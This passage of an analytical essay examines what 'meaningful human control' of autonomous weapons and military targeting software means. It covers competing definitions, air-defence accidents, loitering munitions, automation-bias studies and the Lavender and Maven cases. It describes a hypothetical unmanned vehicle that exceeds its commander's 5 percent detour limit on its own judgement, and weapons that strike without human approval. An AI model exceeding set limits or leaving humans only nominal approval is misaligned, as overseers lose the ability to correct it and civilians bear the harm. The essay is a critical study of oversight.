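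| Simulator study | One driver | Steering | During the drive | 24 people |
| Dutch human-machine teams | Whoever makes a moral decision | Moral decisions | Before and during a mission | Case study with military users |
| NATO's sample requirements | A trained person | The system's behaviour and effects | In use, through choices made in design | Drafts with blank values |
| Control Quality Score | Operator and commander | An agent's obedience, beliefs and irreversible acts | Mainly during a mission | Invented scenario |

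The third column no longer mentions the individual attack, understandably, since an engineer designs a weapon for thousands of attacks and cannot specify each one. But a weapon could meet every general requirement and still strike a bus without anyone having considered that particular strike. The second column also omits the civilians who may be hit, although Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues would consult the people a system affects when setting its moral limits.

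A life-cycle approach also makes it easier to claim human control because a person was involved at some stage. Boardman and McNeish list regulation, procurement, training data, testing, rules of engagement and reviews after a mission as places where people exercise control. All of these matter, but a ministry could cite a thorough design review to excuse leaving an operator no time to think, unless it also had to meet the requirement for operators to have enough time.

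### Command instead of control

Some military researchers would drop the word "control". *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) argues that the word suits machines that people supervise closely, and that close supervision cancels the advantage of autonomy. Like Sparrow, the researchers expect jammed links and slow human decisions to be a handicap. They propose treating the machine more like a subordinate under "mission command", a doctrine in which commanders explain what they want and why, set limits, and let subordinates work out how to do it.

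The term comes from Devitt's *Meaningful human command* (2023), which proposes that commanders write "advance control directives" setting out what a weapon may do in a range of situations. Devitt models these directives on the instructions that patients leave about their future medical care. Hepworth and colleagues rely less on listing permitted actions in advance and more on the machine's ability to interpret the commander's intent.

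Their fictional example is an unmanned vehicle that carries an unconscious soldier to a field hospital. The commander chooses a partly hidden route and orders the vehicle to report back with a recommendation if a detour would add more than 5 percent to the journey time. A fallen tree blocks the track, and the only suitable detour adds 7 percent. The vehicle cannot get its message through, so it takes the detour, and the commander approves this afterwards.

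Most people would want the vehicle to do that, but the idea is harder to defend for a weapon. Hepworth and colleagues describe the 5 percent as a limit that the vehicle exceeded to serve the commander's wider intent. A weapon that applied the same reasoning could leave its assigned valley to follow a launcher because the commander wanted launchers destroyed. The measure on mission parameters that delegates debated in Geneva was meant to prevent this. A human subordinate who exceeds an order can also face a court martial, and Hepworth and colleagues accept that the mutual trust on which mission command depends does not apply to machines.

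They answer that a chain of human decisions always leads to a weapon's use, so responsibility never disappears. The chain does exist, but identifying a person in it does not satisfy tracing, which also requires that someone understood what the machine might do with its freedom. Their case against "control" also depends on defining it as direct oversight with the power to intervene. The Delft philosophers, TNO and NATO's group all allow people to exercise control in advance, so they could accept a clear order with firm limits as control and object only to letting the machine exceed those limits.

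### Whether control is what matters

*What's Wrong with Wanting a "Human in the Loop"?* (Davidovic, 2022) raises three objections that would apply however the requirement for human control was worded. The first is that a system may work better without a person, as some ships' defences do, which makes it hard to insist on a person for the sake of safety. Defenders of human control can concede this for incoming missiles. For other weapons, they can ask for evidence from the conditions in which the weapon will fight, since a machine that does better on average may still fail badly in a situation that nobody tested.

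The second objection, which is more troubling for engineers, is that operators may approve every strike while using a screen designed to make them agree. Developers test a weapon together with its operators, and when the operators wrongly distrust it, the developers change what the operators see. Davidovic imagines operators who hesitate whenever a legitimate target is next to something that looks like a school bus but isn't. The developers remove the misleading detail, the operators then accept the machine's correct advice, and the test scores rise.

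Engineers can answer this objection well by testing disagreement too. Testers can mix wrong suggestions with right ones and count how often operators reject each kind. An operator who accepts 95 of 100 correct suggestions and rejects 90 of 100 wrong ones is exercising judgement, but one who accepts 95 of each is not, even if the army records every strike as a human decision. None of NATO's sample requirements directly includes such a test, though it would be easy to add.

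Davidovic also doubts that choosing one enemy fighter from certain information differs morally from telling a machine to attack anyone in an area who fits a description based on equally good information. If the information is equally good, the point is hard to answer without appealing to human dignity. But it seldom will be, because a commander who writes a description before launch cannot know who will fit it twenty minutes later, and a person who is surrendering may still match it.

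Wood keeps the term "meaningful human control" but rejects the tracking condition. He imagines setting his office thermostat to 72 degrees Fahrenheit. A colleague whose illness makes cold dangerous visits, and the room gets too cold for him because the thermostat has no information about his illness. Wood says that the thermostat was still under his control and that he failed to use it properly. He holds that a weapon, likewise, need not respond to moral reasons. If an anti-tank weapon cannot distinguish tanks from bulldozers, the commander can exercise control before launch by keeping it away from building sites or sending it out at night.

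Defenders can reply that tracking applies to the person and the machine together. A thermostat and its forgetful owner did not respond to the colleague's illness, but the same thermostat with a careful owner would have. This reply saves the condition, but some autonomous weapons with careful limits could then meet it too, contrary to what Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven concluded in 2018.

Wood's own standard is not entirely consistent. He says that somebody who fires blindly into the air has meaningful control over the gun and is just using it negligently. Elsewhere he requires users to know a system well enough to reasonably foresee its effects, which the blind shooter hardly does. Without that requirement, almost any weapon that a person switches on would count as under control. The requirement also brings Wood close to the tracing condition and to the ICRC's demand that users be able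 to anticipate a weapon's effects.

His most valuable distinction is between systems that extend a person's will and systems to which people hand over their will. A commander who carefully plans an autonomous attack may decide more than an analyst who accepts a program's list of targets. If so, the Geneva definition, which covers autonomous weapons but not programs that list targets, may omit the case in which people give up more of the decision.

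### How far the definitions agree

The researchers all reject the idea that a person's presence is enough for human control. Most want that person to understand the system and have the means to influence it, and most count limits set before a mission as a form of control.

This agreement would be stronger evidence if they had reached it separately. Jurriaan van Diggelen, who led the Dutch work, also chairs several NATO groups on meaningful human control. NATO's four-year group included him; Kate Devitt, who proposed "command"; and Frank Flemisch, whose work on ability, authority and responsibility underlies the third of the Delft properties. Despite these ties, van Diggelen, Burken and Vince (2025), in *Capturing the design space of meaningful human control in military systems*, thought it essential to establish common concepts and a shared language.

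Outside this circle, philosophers have partly replaced campaigners as the credited source of meaningful human control. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, first credit Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven with introducing the concept and only later mention Article 36. Liu and Xu find no universally accepted definition and call the concept more a "control philosophy" than a specific theory that people can act on.

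These approaches give different results when an enemy jams the radio of a weapon that can recognise buses and hold fire. Both Delft conditions can be met if somebody understands the weapon. TNO's researchers would ask whether a person had set the rule to spare buses or the weapon had derived it, in which case the weapon would be making a moral decision. NATO's sample requirements could allow the mission if the commander had set limits and could predict the weapon's behaviour well enough, but they do not define "enough". Hepworth and colleagues would let the mission continue within the commander's intent. Under Sahoo's rules, a missed update would restrict the weapon to reversible actions, so it could not fire.

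An engineer therefore cannot yet build one weapon that satisfies all of these definitions and still works usefully when the radio fails. A common meaning is most likely to emerge from how allied armies fill in the blanks in NATO's requirements, because they buy similar weapons and could compare the values they choose. If several of them published how many seconds an operator must have and how many wrong suggestions an operator must catch, other governments would have a specific standard to accept or dispute.

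## How weapons in use change what control means

Where NATO's requirements leave details open, armed forces will probably start from the weapons they already own. Ships' crews have worked for decades with guns that give them a few seconds to intervene, so their navies have in effect decided how much time is enough, whether or not anyone wrote down a figure. Ingvild Bode and Hendrik Huelss, who study international relations at the University of Southern Denmark, argue that such habits produce norms, which can undermine what diplomats agree on.

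### Norms that nobody negotiated

Bode and Huelss (2018) argue in *Autonomous weapons systems and changing norms in international relations* that norms emerge from public debate but also when armed forces develop, test, train with and use weapons, often without anyone stating the norms. Most theories of norms, including Finnemore and Sikkink's, begin with public debate. Bode and Huelss distinguish fundamental norms, about what is morally right, from procedural norms, about what works well in an organisation. They think procedures put fundamental norms into effect, as researchers usually assume, but can also change what those norms mean.

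Guns that defend ships against missiles illustrate how using a weapon can change what control means. Missiles arrive too fast for a crew to aim the gun, so engineers automate the aiming and the navy trains the crew to supervise. Other navies buy similar guns. After some years, officers regard supervising as the proper way to run a gun. By the time a diplomat asks how much human control a weapon needs, the defence ministry already considers supervision enough.

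Such a habit is not yet law, because customary international law requires both widespread practice and a belief that the law demands or permits it. Bode and Huelss accept that American drone strikes did not meet that standard. But the strikes became routine, which made it harder to object to more of them. Bode and Huelss (2017) also take an older example from another writer, the unrestricted submarine warfare of the Second World War, which undermined rules that governments had agreed.

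Huelss, in *Norms are what machines make of them*, argues that people often get their idea of what is normal from the machine. A surveillance system gives its operators a processed version of events, and they decide what to do based on that version. This can happen with simple equipment, long before anyone builds a "killer robot".

One difficulty with the theory is that if a norm is whatever armed forces regularly do, no regular practice can violate a norm. Finnemore and Sikkink keep norms and behaviour separate for this reason. Bode and Huelss reject the separation, so they need evidence that people consider a habit proper as well as convenient, and there is some. *Prospects for the Global Governance of Autonomous Weapons* (Bode, Huelss and colleagues, 2023) records that American delegations in Geneva presented the Phalanx gun and the Aegis air defence system as models of appropriate human-machine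 interaction. Singapore's delegate also cited air defence in September 2026 when he opposed a duty to be able to intervene throughout an operation.

### Air defence and its accidents

Bode and her colleague Tom Watts tested the idea on air defence, where automation has been used longest. By one estimate, 89 states operate air defence systems. *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI* (Bode, 2025) summarises the research. Bode and Watts used public sources to catalogue systems including the Phalanx, the Russian AK-630M and the French Crotale, and examined five cases in which air defences shot down the wrong aircraft. The Crotale automates every decision in detecting and tracking a target, and its operator has a limited time to override the software's choice of sensor.

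Official accounts of the five accidents, some of them from the governments responsible, give an idea of what the operators could still do.

| Aircraft | Weapon | Deaths | What the operators faced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran Air 655, July 1988 | Aegis, on an American cruiser | 290 | The system showed the airliner climbing, but the crew took it for a fighter diving at them |
| British Tornado, March 2003 | American Patriot battery | 2 | The software classified the jet as an anti-radar missile, and the crew fired |
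| US Navy F/A-18, April 2003 | American Patriot battery | 1 | The system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist |
| Malaysia Airlines 17, July 2014 | Buk missile | 298 | The crew has never given a public account |
| Ukraine International 752, January 2020 | Iranian Tor missile | 176 | Iran said that a misaligned radar gave the wrong heading and that the operator could not reach his superiors |

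Bode finds that operators of air defences face three difficulties. They have little to do for long periods and then too much at once, so they lose track of the situation. They do not fully understand how the system classifies what it detects. They may also have only seconds to decide. Bode and colleagues compare these difficulties with what an operator needs according to research on human performance, which is to understand how the system works, understand the situation, and be able to question the machine's output. They conclude that operators of air defences do not meet these conditions, and that a reduced form of control has become an unspoken norm.

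The accidents are strong evidence that supervising automated weapons is hard, but weaker evidence that automation took away control that people used to have. Bode and Watts chose five failures, and nobody knows how often crews correctly held fire. In 1988 the crew was wrong despite correct information on its screen, so a crew that trusted the screen more might have spared the airliner. A crew that had to aim by hand at a fast missile would not have had much control either.

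Armed forces also have some choice in how they use the technology. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) compares the US Army's Patriot with the US Navy's Aegis and finds that the two services developed different habits with similar automation, the army relying on it more readily. If so, more than one norm has developed in air defence.

### Loitering munitions

Bode and Watts's second study covers loitering munitions, which at least 15 armed forces now use. They again built a catalogue from public sources, including manufacturers' descriptions. The models designed to attack people can fly for 15 minutes to six hours and have ranges of 5 to 50 kilometres. A circle with a 5-kilometre radius covers about 79 square kilometres, and one with a 50-kilometre radius covers about 7,850. The longest-ranged models could therefore search an area almost 400 times as large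 as the 20-square-kilometre valley in the half-hour search, although a commander can order a weapon to stay in a single valley.

Manufacturers mostly say that a person approves or supervises each attack. Bode and Watts found that many also hint that their weapons could attack without human involvement. Bode calls this a latent capability and warns that armies may eventually use it. Some may already be doing so. *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* (Bode, 2025) cites press reports that Ukraine uses loitering munitions that strike without human approval in the last stage of flight.

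The best-known case is still unresolved. In March 2021 a United Nations panel reported that forces affiliated with the Libyan government had used the Kargu-2, a small Turkish attack drone, against retreating fighters a year earlier, without human control. The manufacturer, STM, replied that the drone cannot select and attack a target "unless an operator pushes the button". Before the report, STM advertised "both autonomous and manual modes", and a trade article mentioned facial recognition. Bode and colleagues say it is difficult to verify which mode the drones were in.

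Bode reads the design of these weapons as acceptance of weaker control, but STM's reply suggests that this acceptance has limits. The company would have had little reason to deny an attack without an operator if buyers and governments had come to see such attacks as normal. Finnemore and Sikkink would count the denial as evidence that a norm requiring an operator still has some force, regardless of what happened in Libya.

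### Three large powers and 47 experts

The 2023 comparison of China, Russia and the United States finds that all three develop weapons that need less human involvement and try to keep new rules from restricting them. It draws on policy documents, diplomatic statements, reports on weapons programmes and the researchers' observation of the Geneva talks.

- China supports a ban on its own narrow definition, but has published no domestic law against developing such weapons. Its CM-501, CH-901 and WS-43 loitering munitions can reportedly fly by themselves and identify and locate targets. For the weapons outside the ban, Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* says, China would require "appropriate" human involvement.
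- Russia has called autonomous weapons a thing of the future and wanted existing systems left out of the debate. Its experts nevertheless used experience with existing systems to argue that autonomy makes weapons more precise.
- The United States was at first fairly open to critical discussion in Geneva. Its delegations put more weight on the benefits of autonomy as competition with China and Russia grew and the Pentagon invested more in AI.

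The American shift fits the theory that practice changes what governments consider appropriate. It fits equally well with the simpler explanation that a government decides what it wants to buy and then defends that choice. The comparison also covers arsenals and speeches much more than operators. It includes little about how long a Chinese or Russian crew has to refuse a strike, the kind of practice most important for testing the theory.

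A later project asked experts what armed forces ought to do. *Governing AI Technologies in Military Systems from the Bottom Up* (Nadibaidze, 2025), a "map of practices" available from SIPRI, draws on interviews and a survey with eight open questions. Participants then discussed a draft at two workshops. By July 2025, 47 people had taken part, including current and former soldiers, lawyers, engineers and campaigners. The researchers sorted the participants' answers into eight themes, such as testing, training and the ability to intervene.

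Some of the advice is specific. Operators should be able to check a system's output against other sources. Armies should slow decisions down, which one participant called "tactical patience", unless a threat is closing fast. Buyers should write contracts that let them demand changes at no extra cost if a system drifts in a way that reduces human control. The map includes a warning against shrinking a person's role to "a veto or nominal approval".

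Despite its title, the map is a list of recommendations and does not measure how many armies follow them. The participants spoke for themselves, so a soldier's answer is not evidence of an army's policy. But the map shows that people who work with these systems can describe a stronger standard than the one Bode finds in air defence, which makes it harder to call the weaker standard inevitable.

### How readily people defer to a machine

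Bode's argument depends partly on automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's output over one's own judgement or other evidence. Three studies suggest how large this bias is.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, put 80 students in a simple flight simulation. All of them had instruments showing the same information, and some also had an automated aid that usually warned them of events they had to respond to. When the aid failed to give a warning, students who had it responded correctly to 59 percent of those events, compared with 97 percent for students without it.

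*Overtrust in AI recommendations about whether or not to kill* (Holbrook et al., 2024) reports two experiments with 558 people in total. Participants briefly saw images marked as enemies or civilians, then had to remember which was which and decide whether to fire. A robot then gave a random opinion. When it disagreed with them, participants usually changed their minds, and their accuracy fell from about 70 percent to about 50 percent, no better than chance.

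Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, and Lauren Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on telling friendly aircraft from enemy ones (*Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, 2024). Participants could change their answer after advice from a person or an AI system. Those who knew least about AI were slightly averse to its advice, those who knew a little trusted it too much, and this overtrust levelled off among those who knew most. A short training course might therefore make an operator worse at catching an AI system's mistakes.

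None of the three studies recruited people whose job is to select targets. Trained officers might be better at resisting bad advice, or stress and fatigue might make them worse at it. Holbrook's participants also had only a fleeting memory to compare with the robot's advice, so deferring to it was more reasonable than it looks. An officer with a video feed and a map has more evidence, if there is time to look at it.

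### Gaza

Decision-support systems make this weakness matter even when no weapon is autonomous, because a human still has to judge what the software suggests.

Israel's armed forces acknowledge using software to help analysts produce targets in Gaza, but how much the analysts rely on it is disputed. In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham, citing six unnamed intelligence officers, reported in *+972 Magazine* that a system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Officers reportedly spent about 20 seconds on each name before authorising a strike, mainly to check that the target was a man, although they knew the system was wrong in about 10 percent of cases.

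The Israeli military denied this. It said that it does not use AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one, that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts must examine each target independently.

If the officers' account is right, the human check only confirmed that a target was a man, so it would have passed nearly every man listed by mistake. A 10 percent error rate on a list of 37,000 people means 3,700 were listed by mistake. At 20 seconds a name, one officer could have approved the whole list in about 26 eight-hour days. Outsiders cannot confirm either account without the military's records. Both sides agree that a person has to approve the target, but they disagree about what that person does before approving it.

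### Maven and the school in Minab

The United States used a decision-support system on a larger scale in the war that it and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. Newsweek reported in November 2026, in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, that the Maven system, which Palantir now supplies, helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, an average of about one every 86 seconds. Many people work on targets at once, and they may have prepared some targets before the war, so the rate is not a measure of how long anyone spent on a particular strike.

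One strike hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children. Press reports citing American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. By 26 November, the Pentagon had not released its findings. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026).

Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time, while the company was in a contract dispute with the Pentagon. The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said a human makes the final decision, and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike. It is plausible that he did not know, because Anthropic cannot see how the military uses the model once the model is installed. That also means he could not know whether the human who decided had a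 real chance to notice the school.

The three reported causes would call for different remedies. An outdated file can mislead even an officer who works entirely on paper, and the remedy is to check the file against recent pictures. If a superior ignored a warning, someone knew enough to stop the strike, and the chain of command failed. Only the third cause, reliance on AI, would make Minab a case of software weakening human control. All three may have contributed, and outsiders cannot say how much each did until the Pentagon publishes its findings.

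### Nominal control

Control is nominal when somebody approves a strike without the time or knowledge to refuse it, though that person may still take the blame. Bode argues that placing a person at the end of a process gives only the appearance of control, because most of the choices were made earlier, when people prepared the data and set up the system.

The time an officer takes to approve a strike is, by itself, a poor test of human control. An officer who approves one in 20 seconds may be relying on colleagues who studied the building for a week, which can be a reasonable division of work. An officer who takes an hour but sees only the program's own summary has little basis for doubting it. It is more useful to ask what information could have led the officer to refuse, whether the officer received it before the strike, and what would have happened after a refusal. Refusal rates would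 also help, because officers who approve every target on a list they know to be 10 percent wrong are giving only nominal approval, however long they take.

The person's purpose also matters. Bode notes that people in the debate have given the human the tasks of catching errors, stopping a malfunction, slowing decisions down, protecting dignity and answering for the result. A signature is enough to identify who must answer for a strike, but not to catch an error.

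### Whether software erodes moral agency

In *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control*, Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, argues that working inside such systems narrows people's capacity to make moral decisions, even when they formally remain in charge.

She rejects the idea that weapons are neutral tools that people use as they wish. An operator of an AI targeting system is one part of a network of sensors, software and screens, and that network determines what the operator sees and how soon the next decision comes. The US Army's ATLAS project, for example, aimed to let vehicle crews find and engage targets three times faster than by hand. The software gives the gunner a list of "objects of interest" to choose from, and the gunner may never notice an object that isn't on the list.

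Schwarz's account of responsibility comes from Fischer and Ravizza, the philosophers on whom Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also rely. Moral agents must see themselves as responsible, know enough to foresee what may happen, and make the decision through a process that is their own. She identifies three pressures against this:

- People tend to answer a computer with quick, automatic reasoning, which ignores doubt and missing evidence, when a decision to kill calls for slow deliberation.
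- They often cannot tell how the software reached its result. In one of her examples, an image classifier separated wolves from dogs by looking for snow in the background.
- The system rewards speed, which leaves less time to deliberate or to find out.

The researchers in the wolf example deliberately chose training pictures that would produce the mistake, to see whether people would notice. That makes the example less alarming than it sounds, but a targeting system could still pick up a similar shortcut by accident.

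Her critics can answer that targeting by humans was never free of these faults. People relied on screens and deferred to superiors long before software produced lists of targets. On 29 August 2021, American forces in Kabul followed a white car for about eight hours, decided that its driver was a bomber and fired a missile, killing an aid worker and nine members of his family, seven of them children. No program had picked the target. Analysts had time and live video but mistook ordinary errands for preparations for an attack.

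Software might also prevent some mistakes. The United States has argued in Geneva since 2018 that autonomy can reduce civilian harm by making force more accurate. A program could compare every proposed target with recent satellite pictures and a list of schools, and the check would be as thorough for the thousandth target as for the first. If outdated intelligence did cause the strike on Minab, the targeting process lacked this kind of check.

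This answers part of Schwarz's case by showing that the older practice is a poor ideal and that her argument needs a comparison with it, which she does not make. But it does not solve the problem of scale. Suppose officers working by hand strike 100 targets and hit the wrong people in 2 percent of the strikes, or twice. With software that halves the error rate but lets them strike 1,000 targets, they hit the wrong people ten times, even though each decision is more likely to be right. An army could use the same software to check 100 targets more thoroughly, but armies have mostly advertised it as a way to work faster.

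Schwarz is also right that some decisions are not about accuracy. A soldier may recognise a lawful target and still spare it, out of pity or because the attack seems pointless. A program that ranks targets gives no reason to spare one, and an officer with hundreds of names to clear has little chance to think of a reason. Nobody has measured how often officers used to show such restraint, so it is hard to say how much software has reduced it.

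### Has practice fixed a weaker meaning?

Bode concludes that armed forces have unintentionally come to treat a reduced form of control as appropriate. The evidence is good for air defence. Many states have operated air defence systems for decades, crews have only seconds to act, and governments openly defend this level of control as proper. Few governments want to change it, and they have good reasons in the case of guns that shoot down missiles.

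It is less clear that the standard has spread to weapons that search for people or to lists of human targets. STM denied that the Kargu-2 attacks by itself, Israel denied that its officers simply follow Lavender, and Amodei pointed to the human who makes the final decision. All three appealed to the rule that a person decides. None argued that 20 seconds of review, or no person at all, would be good enough. Practice has therefore settled a minimal version of control, in which somebody must approve the strike. How much that person must know and how much time they must have are still open to argument, and officials avoid giving figures.

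That gap is convenient for armed forces, and it may close in the way Bode fears if nobody objects to particular cases. The response to Minab will be a fair test. If the Pentagon's inquiry treats a hurried or uninformed approval as a failure, and commanders must then meet a minimum standard before approving a target, the thin version will have met resistance from within military practice. If investigators stop once they find that a human approved the strike, officers will learn that control requires only approval.
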